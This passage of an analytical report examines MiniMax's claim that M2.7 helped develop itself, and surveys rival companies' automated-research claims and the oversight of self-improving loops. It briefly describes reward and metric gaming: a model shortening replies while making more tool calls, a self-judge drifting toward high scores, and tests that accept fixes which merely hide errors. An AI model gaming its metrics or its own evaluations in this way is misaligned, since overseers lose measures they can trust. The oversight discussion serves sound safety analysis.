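| 2 | Finding its own weaknesses and choosing the remedy | The agent notices that it repeats itself and decides to add the check |
| 3 | What it learns from next | The agent decides to practise on date errors and collects suitable tasks |
| 4 | How it adapts after release | While working for the shop, the agent decides which lessons to keep |
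| 5 | The improvement process itself | The agent changes how it finds and tests improvements, and later rounds use the new method |

The researchers classified 491 existing papers and put 75.4% (about 370) at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5.

雷峰网 reports that the paper places most systems in use from leading companies between Levels 1 and 2. Levels 3 and 4 exist as scattered early examples in fields such as software engineering, and Level 5 exists only in a few restricted laboratory prototypes. Another press account, 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), puts most current systems higher, at Levels 2 to 3.

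The scale measures control, not results, so a high level does not mean fast progress. A Level 5 system could redesign its improvement process and make it worse. People may still set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release at Level 5. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) separates structural from effective recursion. Roughly, a structurally recursive process can change itself, and an effectively recursive one gets better by doing so.

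Other scales use similar labels for different things, so a company's claim to have reached "Level 2" means little unless it names the scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the evidence for a claim from L0 to L3. Its L2 requires that a system's changes to its own improvement process govern later rounds of improvement, which is close to Level 5 in the table.

### The argument that M2.7 helped develop itself

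MiniMax's statement that M2.7 took part in its own evolution depends on four premises:

1. An internal version of M2.7 did research work.
2. That work affected the training of the released version.
3. The internal version and the released version count as the same model.
4. Without this help, the released version would have been worse or later.

#### Did it do research work?

MiniMax says M2.7 built the research harness and "autonomously triages failed training runs on our own infrastructure". Only the company can confirm this, but M2.7 can demonstrably read logs and fix code.

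A critic could accept all of this and still deny that it is research, because people had the ideas, set the specifications and made the critical decisions, while the agent did a technician's work. MiniMax can answer that running experiments takes up much of a researcher's time, and that a human colleague who did this work would be listed as a contributor. The premise only requires that some of the work was research, and on that reading it is very probably true.

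#### Did the work affect the released version?

The best evidence is MiniMax's statement that the model worked on skills for reinforcement learning experiments "when developing M2.7", which places at least some of the work before the release.

MiniMax has not shown that those experiments affected the final weights. It has not named a setting, bug fix or piece of data that came from M2.7 and went into the final training run. An experiment may fail, finish too late, or produce a result that goes into a later model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* credits self-evolution with some of the gains from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7. But MiniMax also says M2.7 was the first model to take a deep part in its own development, so the gains up to M2.5 need another explanation.

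MiniMax's best reply is that when a team shares code, once the agent fixes a fault in the training program, every later run uses the corrected program, including the final one, and nobody has to trace the effect. The premise is likely but unproven, and the company could settle the matter by publishing a few dated merge requests.

#### Are the two versions the same model?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase refers to. For M2.7, neither possible answer describes a model improving itself. If the internal version had the same weights as the release, its training was already over and its work came too late to affect them. If it had different weights, it helped to make a different model.

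MiniMax could reply that a model under development is like a student who revises her own timetable and, months later, knows more but is still the same student. The comparison works if training continued from the internal version's weights. If MiniMax instead retrained older weights with better settings, the internal version was a predecessor that contributed to a different model. The company has not said which it did.

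A second reply is to define the "self" more broadly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the improving system as a whole research operation, which can include its human researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself. MiniMax's launch post can be read this way, since it refers to the "self-evolution of both the model and the organization". On this view, the self that improved is MiniMax, and M2.7 is one part of it. The third premise is then easy to accept, but the claim is much less striking, because companies have long used their products and tools to make better ones.

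#### Would the result have been worse or later?

MiniMax wrote that the system delivers models faster. The short gap between M2.5 and M2.7 is weak evidence of this, because M2.7 reused so much of M2.5. MiniMax has not published a comparison of development with and without the agent.

The answer also depends on what MiniMax would have used instead of M2.7. If the alternative was to have people read every log, the agent very likely saved time. But MiniMax had M2.5, which was almost as good at repairing software and could presumably have fixed many of the same faults. M2.7 was much better in the machine-learning competitions, so it may have been the better research assistant, but nobody outside the company can tell how much that difference helped.

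The claim that M2.7 "helped" does not require the fourth premise. A nurse who assists at an operation has helped, even if another nurse was available. But in this sense, "helped" means only that M2.7 took part. To claim that M2.7 improved itself or made development faster, MiniMax needs the fourth premise, which is the one it has the least evidence for.

### Four hard cases

It is easy to define self-improvement so broadly that ordinary engineering qualifies. Four borderline cases help to show where M2.7's work differs from that.

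A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a computer can run. It is often written in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. Suppose programmers add a method for producing faster programs. The old compiler translates the new compiler's source code, and the new compiler then translates that same code again. The resulting copy runs faster, taking eight minutes for a job that used to take ten. Another round changes nothing, because it produces an identical copy. The gain lasts, and it came from applying the compiler to itself, but people had the idea and the process stops after one step. M2.7 did more in the 100-round loop, where it both found the changes and applied them.

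A conventional program can search for training settings by trying many combinations and keeping the one that trains the best model. The model improves, but the program doesn't get any better at searching. 虎嗅网's overview treats searches of this kind as AI improving something else. M2.7's search for sampling settings is harder to classify. If M2.7 found better settings for itself, it would run the next search with them, so the improvement would carry over to the next search. But it may have been tuning a different model.

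Engineers at AI laboratories now routinely use their company's existing model to write training code. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's statement that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. If that counts as self-improvement, every laboratory whose programmers use its own model has a self-improving model, and M2.7 was not the first. One test is to replace the model with a competitor's. If the engineers get equally good code, the result does not depend on the model coming from their own company. Much of M2.7's work in the research workflow resembles this kind of use, because people choose the experiments.

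Suppose M2.7 builds a new harness that would help any other model too. Its pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, and a competitor's model goes from 48% to 58% in the same harness. M2.7 has built a better tool, but its lead has not grown. Many researchers would still call this self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in software agents the term now covers loops that improve something outside a frozen model. This usage is reasonable if the "self" is the model and its harness together, since M2.7 made the change and then works with it. It is misleading if readers take the "self" to be the weights.

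M2.7's work on the harness is self-improvement if M2.7 chose the changes and later used the result. Its work on training runs is closer to the third case, where a model does useful work for the people improving it.

### MiniMax's four claims on the scale

Applied to MiniMax's claims, the five-level scale gives these results:

| Claim | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| M2.7 built the research harness | The tools for later experiments | 1, rising to 2 where the agent revises its own skills and memory |
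| M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of the workflow | Training runs and their code | Mostly 1 |
| M2.7 revised a coding harness over 100 rounds | The harness | 2, if M2.7 is the model that uses it |
| M2.7 won medals in machine-learning competitions | Small models and notes for one competition | None |

The 100-round loop is the clearest Level 2 case. M2.7 looked for the causes of failure, chose fixes and decided which to keep, while MiniMax chose the goal. The loop does not reach Level 5, because M2.7 followed the same six steps in every round.

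In the daily workflow, the agent makes some decisions of its own when it diagnoses a failed run. But diagnosing a fault in a run is different from finding a weakness in the model, and the researchers still decide what to try. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes development at the lower levels of the scale as largely human-led, which fits this claim well. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) uses a stricter scale, designed for robots. Its bottom level, L0, includes systems whose improvement loop people still drive, so the workflow would not count as self-improvement on that scale.

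The research harness is harder to classify. When the agent revises the harness's skills and memory, it changes a small part of the process that improves MiniMax's models, which has the structure of Level 5. But, as Chen and colleagues point out, an improver that can change itself is not necessarily more effective. MiniMax has not shown that experiments went better after such revisions, so the published evidence supports Level 2 at most.

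The competitions do not belong on the scale, even though MiniMax calls them its most direct evidence. M2.7 improved its entries, but its notes were probably not kept after each competition, so M2.7 itself did not improve. The competitions show that M2.7 has skills that self-improvement would need, such as training a model and learning from a poor result, but they do not show that it has used those skills on itself.

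### "Trains itself" and similar descriptions

M2.7 only helped to look after training runs that researchers had planned, so it is wrong to say that it "trains itself". In October 2026, 雷峰网 reported that no Chinese developer had yet dared to let an AI rewrite the weights of its underlying model.

The Decoder's headline, that M2.7 "reportedly helped develop itself", is much closer to the sources. "Helped" allows for the researchers' part in the work, and "reportedly" shows that the information comes from the company.

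Coverage of other systems is sometimes less careful. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as "creating better versions of itself", then explains that the system creates variations of AI models and alters their training. A reader who saw that phrase in an article about M2.7 would probably picture a model producing its successor alone. MiniMax expects that to become possible but has not claimed that M2.7 did it.

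## What the claim says about automating AI research

If M2.7 is an early stage of the fully autonomous development that MiniMax expects, the pace of AI progress will come to depend less on how many researchers a laboratory can hire. The idea that machines could design better machines is older than language models. According to 虎嗅网's beginners' guide, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines takes intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

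The inference from M2.7 to faster progress has four steps:

1. Agents already do a real share of the work of AI research.
2. Their share grows with each new model.
3. As it grows, neither computing power nor human judgement becomes the limit.
4. The gains compound, because each model speeds up work on the next by more than research gets harder.

Someone can accept most of this and still not expect progress to keep accelerating. Suppose a company used to need twelve months to develop a new model, and agents cut that to six. If every later model also takes six months, progress is twice as fast as before but no longer accelerating. It keeps accelerating only if each model takes less time than the last, for example five months for the next one and four for the one after that.

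### What other developers counted

MiniMax's 2026 claim followed a similar one that OpenAI made in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's team was surprised by how much the model sped up its own development. Such an impression isn't measured against a baseline, and people who enjoy using a tool may overestimate the time it saves them.

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a self-improvement score, the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index, with GPT-5.6. The tests cover repairing research systems, speeding up programs for graphics processors, improving training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. But OpenAI did not publish the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so 虎嗅网 warns against reading 57.9% as a pass rate or as progress towards a finished self-improving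 system.

Without the index's weights, a higher score doesn't show which abilities improved. If the index were a plain average of two parts, repairing research systems and helping to improve another model, GPT-5.5's 41.7% could consist of 60.0% and 23.4%. If the repair score alone then rose to 92.4%, the average would reach 57.9% without any progress in improving models. Equal gains in both parts could produce the same rise, and would be far more significant for acceleration.

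Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, made a more concrete claim on 17 September 2026, when its founder Tang Jie announced that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had built the inference system for a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash. An inference system is the software that runs a finished model for its users, splitting the work among many chips and managing each conversation's temporary data. Engineers usually tune it by hand. According to 雷峰网, the agent built the system from scratch in two weeks on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips. The finished system handled all of the model's live traffic, with 3.2 times the throughput of the initial baseline.

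That multiple depends on how good the baseline was. If it was the agent's own first working version, much of the gain could come from fixing obvious inefficiencies. Zhipu's comparison with Nvidia is more informative. The company says the system used its hardware about as efficiently as mainstream Nvidia processors are used, at about the same cost per token. Neither comparison shows how long Zhipu's engineers would have needed, or how much they specified in advance.

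ModelBest, another Chinese company, did give a human comparison. It says AI wrote ForgeTrain, a complete program for pre-training models, which matched the speed of Nvidia's established Megatron-LM after eight hours and passed it after two and a half days. The company estimates that the same work would take three to five leading engineers more than six months, or at least 18 person-months. That estimate is hard to check. Megatron-LM's code is also public, so the model may have learned from it in training, and matching a known design is easier than finding a new one.

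| Developer and system | What the agents did | What the developer counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, M2.7 | Ran and repaired reinforcement learning experiments | 30% to 50% of the workload | The unit and the method |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Found training bugs, managed deployment, evaluated tests | The team's impression of speed | A comparison without the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Took tests based on research work | A combined score of 57.9% | The full tasks, weights and formula |
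| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Built an inference system in two weeks | 3.2 times the initial throughput | The human time it replaced |
| ModelBest, ForgeTrain | Wrote a pre-training program | 2.5 days to pass Megatron-LM | How much people specified |

These companies all gain from announcing such results, but they describe similar work, and much of it produced software that others can see run or fail. So agents very likely now do a real share of the engineering in AI research. The figures cannot show whose agents do the most, because one is a share of labour, another is a test score, and two measure the speed of the resulting software.

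### MiniMax after M2.7

MiniMax's next models offer a way to check whether the agents' share of the work grew. In its launch post for M3, released on 1 June 2026, MiniMax credited the model's progress to a new attention mechanism, which let it read up to a million tokens at once, and to more realistic training. For that training, the company built a simulated user who changes requirements, discusses solutions and switches tasks within one session. M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, 2.8 points more than M2.7.

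MiniMax called this "frontier-level performance", but Yan Junjie later described M3 as a setback. Artificial Analysis gives M3 only 19 points on its Intelligence Index, in a newer and harder version than the one on which M2.7 scored 50. M4 scores 47 on the newer version, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a recent edition of the test of work in a computer terminal, M3 solved 2% of the tasks and M4 solved 56%.

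M4 also has 2.74 trillion weights, about twelve times as many as M2.7, and uses 66 billion of them on each token.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous model listed | Agents' share, as MiniMax stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 18 March | 34, after M2.5 | 30% to 50% of the daily workload in reinforcement learning |
| M3 | 1 June | 75 | No figure |
| M4 | 3 December | 185 | About 15% of post-training research computing |

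MiniMax does not appear to have updated the 30% to 50% figure for either later model. The M4 figure counts computing, so it cannot show a trend. But the agents seem to have taken on more kinds of work. M2.7's stated role was mainly in running experiments, while early versions of M4 also built training data and improved the infrastructure.

M4's training tasks give an idea of what such data work involves. 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了* describes a system called MSynth, which divides each task into a request, an environment to work in and a check on the result. An automatic procedure with three roles then tests the task itself. Applied to the online shop's 29 February crash, it might work like this:

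- The Author writes the request, sets up the faulty shop and adds tests for the repair.
- The Solver tries to repair the shop independently.
- The Reviewer examines the outcome. It should reject the task if the tests accept a "repair" that merely hides the error message, or if they refuse a correct repair because it differs from the expected one.

MSynth also looks for patterns in the failures of models already in use and creates tasks to address them. For example, if M4 often mishandled dates, it would get more tasks involving dates. In the earlier M2 pipelines, MiniMax's engineers wrote the templates and grading standards for whole-application tasks. Automating more of this work brings a system closer to choosing what it learns from next, which is Level 3 on the five-level scale. MiniMax has not said whether models or people make the final choice of subjects.

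In the M4 launch post, MiniMax listed "RSI" between domain knowledge and chip design among the abilities it had evaluated. It placed M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of them. This claim is about how well M4 performs on research-like tasks, and a model can score well on those even if its maker gives it little of the real work.

### Computing power as the limit

Even with agents working around the clock, a laboratory can run only as many experiments as its chips allow. MiniMax's account of M4 is mostly about this problem. The company wrote that it "hit the power wall" on several kinds of chip during most stages of development, which suggests that those chips were running close to their limits. It also had too little high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive memory next to the processor. China has a limited supply of this memory.

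MiniMax also wants to use more computing. M4's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much as its pre-training, and the results were still improving when it ended. MiniMax plans to raise that proportion to half, which would increase the total for both stages by a quarter if pre-training stayed the same. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a rebuilt training system that runs on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run models. An agent can plan a run on this scale in minutes, but carrying it out still requires the chips.

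One reason to think computing might hold back progress less than this suggests is that better methods reduce the amount a model needs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that outsiders overestimate the computing behind frontier models. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A blogger reviewing M4 on 虎嗅网 thinks this happened because AI has made researchers more productive, and half-jokingly calls it a kind of recursive self-improvement.

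Kaplan's figures do not show that AI agents caused the savings in computing, since a better method would save as much if a person found it. The figures also cover only the training of finished models, not the many experiments it takes to find better methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The other reason is that agents can make the chips do more. Reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30% to 40% of MiniMax's research computing. Suppose the share is 35%, and an agent raises throughput by a factor of 3.2, as Zhipu's did. If all of this work ran that much faster, it would need only 11% of the company's research computing. The 24% freed up would let the company do about a third more research of every kind. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reinforcement learning also involves updating weights and waiting for tools,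 which a faster inference system does not speed up.

Such a gain also gets harder to repeat, because a system that already uses its chips about as efficiently as the best alternatives has less waste left to remove. M4's designers found another way to save, with a new attention mechanism that cuts the stored data for each token to a quarter of the previous version's. Most of that data now sits on cheaper solid-state drives. The company reports that the model generates text eight times as fast as a result. MiniMax presents this change to the model's architecture as the invention of its own team.

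Agents also use computing power, and any part of M4's 15% used for their own reading and writing was unavailable for experiments. This can be worthwhile if the agents prevent failed runs, but MiniMax has not published how many runs they saved.

### Who decides what to try

Writing code for an experiment is easier to automate than deciding which experiment is worth running. According to 虎嗅网, most agents tested on AI4AI-Bench did not modify the core learning algorithm and engaged only superficially with how training works. Such an agent can adjust settings and repair code, but it would not have invented CISPO, the formula MiniMax uses to turn rewards into new weights.

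ModelBest divides the work between AI and engineers in a similar way. According to 雷峰网, AI is deeply involved in building the company's software for AI, but does not yet decide what to train or why. The company's engineers now set standards and measurements. Tang Jie, whose company has one of the most ambitious programmes, says the hardest problem is getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how to evaluate its own training.

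MiniMax made such a judgement while developing M4, which it wanted to use fewer tokens. The obvious method is to penalise long reasoning, but a model can respond by thinking less in each turn and then making more tool calls and corrections. Its average reply gets shorter, while the whole job may use as many tokens as before. MiniMax therefore penalised both the reasoning and the number of turns, and total output fell by about 20% in one set of software tasks, according to 雷峰网. An agent told to minimise reply length could easily have stopped at penalising long reasoning, because that alone would have improved its measurement.

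In explaining M4, Yan Junjie also gave people a larger role than the argument for acceleration might suggest. Yan told 凤凰网科技 and others at a company event that specialists in various fields should move from preparing data to improving the model itself, and that development becomes very fast when they do. Agents may have made this possible by doing the programming that these specialists cannot, but MiniMax was still bringing more human expertise into the process.

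None of this proves that judgement will remain a human task. AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, produced a better agent in eight days than its company's engineers had in two years. However, that task had a clear score, and people had chosen it. Success in research where nobody yet knows what to measure would be much stronger evidence that AI can take over judgement.

### Whether the gains compound

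M3 is the closest thing in MiniMax's record to a natural test of compounding. The company had written that its research harness drove the cycle behind "the next generation of models", and M3 was that generation. If M2.7's help had been enough to outweigh everything else, M3 should have been a success.

Yan blames the organisation for what went wrong. Only one department worked on language models while MiniMax was developing M3. Afterwards, it put the whole company on language models for five months. Over the year it rebuilt its infrastructure, including its computing clusters, storage and sandboxes. An agent that diagnoses failed runs quickly cannot make up for a company dividing its effort among text, video and other products.

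The agent may still have been useful, since M3 might have been worse or later without it. MiniMax must also have begun work on M3's new architecture well before M2.7's release, so help with reinforcement learning would have come too late to affect the architecture. But M3 shows that one model's contribution to the next can be smaller than the effect of ordinary management decisions.

The gaps between MiniMax's releases grew from 34 days to 75 and then to 185, but this is weaker evidence against a speedup in development than it seems. M2.7 reused M2.5's architecture, while M4 was a far larger project whose design had started a year earlier. MiniMax also released smaller models in between. A fair comparison would need projects of similar difficulty.

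M4's success does not settle how much agents contributed to the improvement. Between M3 and M4, MiniMax changed the model's size and architecture, the organisation, the infrastructure and the amount of reinforcement learning, and it apparently gave agents more to do. Any of these changes could explain much of the improvement. According to IT之家, Ryan Lee of MiniMax says M4.1 is in development and that the company has found a way to expand reinforcement learning further. Lee expects the gap to Claude Opus 5.5 to shrink but does not promise that M4.1 will close it.

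The loop Zhipu describes comes closer to compounding. Tang Jie summarises it as the model optimising the system while the system serves the model. Zhipu also stores successful optimisations in a library for use on similar problems. A faster inference system lets the agent make more attempts for the same money, which may or may not lead to better ideas, but it does not make GLM-5.3 better at engineering. Zhipu could test for compounding by having the agent build a second inference system of similar difficulty, with and without the library. If the work took two weeks without the library and one week with it, Zhipu would have evidence that an earlier improvement made a later one easier.

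虎嗅网 separates four achievements: improvements that last, a loop that runs by itself within set limits, a system that gets better at improving, and gains that stay reliable and controllable on new tasks. It judged that AI systems had achieved the first two by September 2026. It did not find enough public evidence that any system had become better at improving, and it considered reliable control far from solved. Developments at MiniMax and Zhipu since then fit that assessment.

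### Two readings of M2.7

At launch, VentureBeat treated M2.7 as a sign that the whole industry was changing. The case for this reading is that M2.7 was optimising infrastructure that later model runs would use. Raschka regards MiniMax's figures as examples of how the company uses its own model, but still finds them noteworthy for this reason. A repair to the training program helps every model trained with it afterwards, so it has a wider effect than improving one customer's spreadsheet.

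In the following months, as this reading would predict, other companies reported agents doing larger engineering jobs, and MiniMax extended agents' work from experiments to data and infrastructure. According to The Decoder, MiniMax says M2.7 cut recovery time from failures in live systems to under three minutes on several occasions. A similar improvement on a training cluster could save a lot, because thousands of expensive chips would spend less time idle. Zhipu plans to spend about 60% of the $5 billion it recently raised on making its next major model "fully self-trained".

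On the other reading, M2.7 is ordinary engineering automation under a new name. Programmers have always automated the tedious parts of their work, and reading logs, restarting failed jobs and searching for good settings are obvious candidates. M2.7's best-known changes to a harness were all familiar techniques. In 2026, one tool could for the first time handle so many of these tasks, including ones nobody had described in advance.

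Companies also have a financial reason to choose the grander name. 雷峰网 writes that the words "Self-Training" in a Chinese start-up's business plan raise its valuation by at least a fifth, and that Zhipu's shares rose 8.29% on the day of its announcement. MiniMax released M2.7 only two months after listing in Hong Kong. The label is therefore poor evidence for anything beyond the work it describes, though this incentive doesn't make MiniMax's claims false.

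The two readings mostly agree about what M2.7 did but differ about what follows from it. So far, the published record favours the more modest reading, because it contains good evidence that agents save engineering work but little evidence that each round of improvement makes the next one larger. That reading may not hold for M2.7's successors, even if it is right about M2.7. Each round could start to make the next one larger once agents choose good experiments as reliably as they now repair bad runs. The most useful early signs would be fewer researcher hours per successful experiment from one model to the next, and a later model that beats an earlier one at improving the same system.

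### Oversight of such loops

People who oversee a self-improving system need a measure of improvement that the system cannot distort, which is hard to get when the same model does the work and judges it. 虎嗅网 cites Meta-Rewarding, a method in which a model judges answers and also judges its own judgements. Over time, that second judge drifted towards high scores. If training relies on such a judge, scores can rise steadily while the model gets no better.

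M4's three-role procedure deals with part of this problem by looking for tests that a model could exploit. It would be less reliable if the Reviewer and the Solver ran on the same model, as with the tester and developer in an agent team. 虎嗅网 recommends keeping the evaluator, the hidden tests and the permissions outside the control of the system that is improving, and giving people the final veto.

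The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would avoid this problem because it changes its own code only after formally proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can yet prove this about a change to a large training program, so today's loops rely on tests, and a harmful change can pass all of them.

Human review is the usual safeguard, but agents can produce more than people can read. MiniMax's showpiece for M4 was a web browser that the model wrote in 24 hours, starting from an empty folder. The model made more than 4,000 tool calls and produced about 120,000 lines of code, according to 凤凰网科技. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 240 hours, or six working weeks, to check that one day's output. Reviewers can sample the code or have other models examine it, but both methods let some faults through. If the code is a training program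 rather than a browser, a missed fault can affect every later model, including the ones that will help to look for faults.

Some people within the industry share this concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that no laboratory has solved alignment (making a system act as people intend) and monitoring (noticing when it does not) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed over the long term.

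MiniMax has published little about how it handles these risks and has not described the guardrails in M2.7's research harness. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, covers the version that customers use in its entry *MiniMax Agent*. Users can pause or stop the agent at any time and see a record of its reasoning and actions, but the entry lists "None found" under technical guardrails and safety measures. MiniMax may have stricter controls on its internal research agent, but outsiders have no way to tell.

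MiniMax has promised to release M4's weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, TechNode reports. For M2.7, it had explained its restrictions by citing its reputation rather than safety. Holding back the weights is sensible, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. But customers can already use M4 through MiniMax's own services, and early versions were building training data and changing infrastructure inside the company before the release to customers. MiniMax has not said whether anyone evaluated those versions before they began that work.
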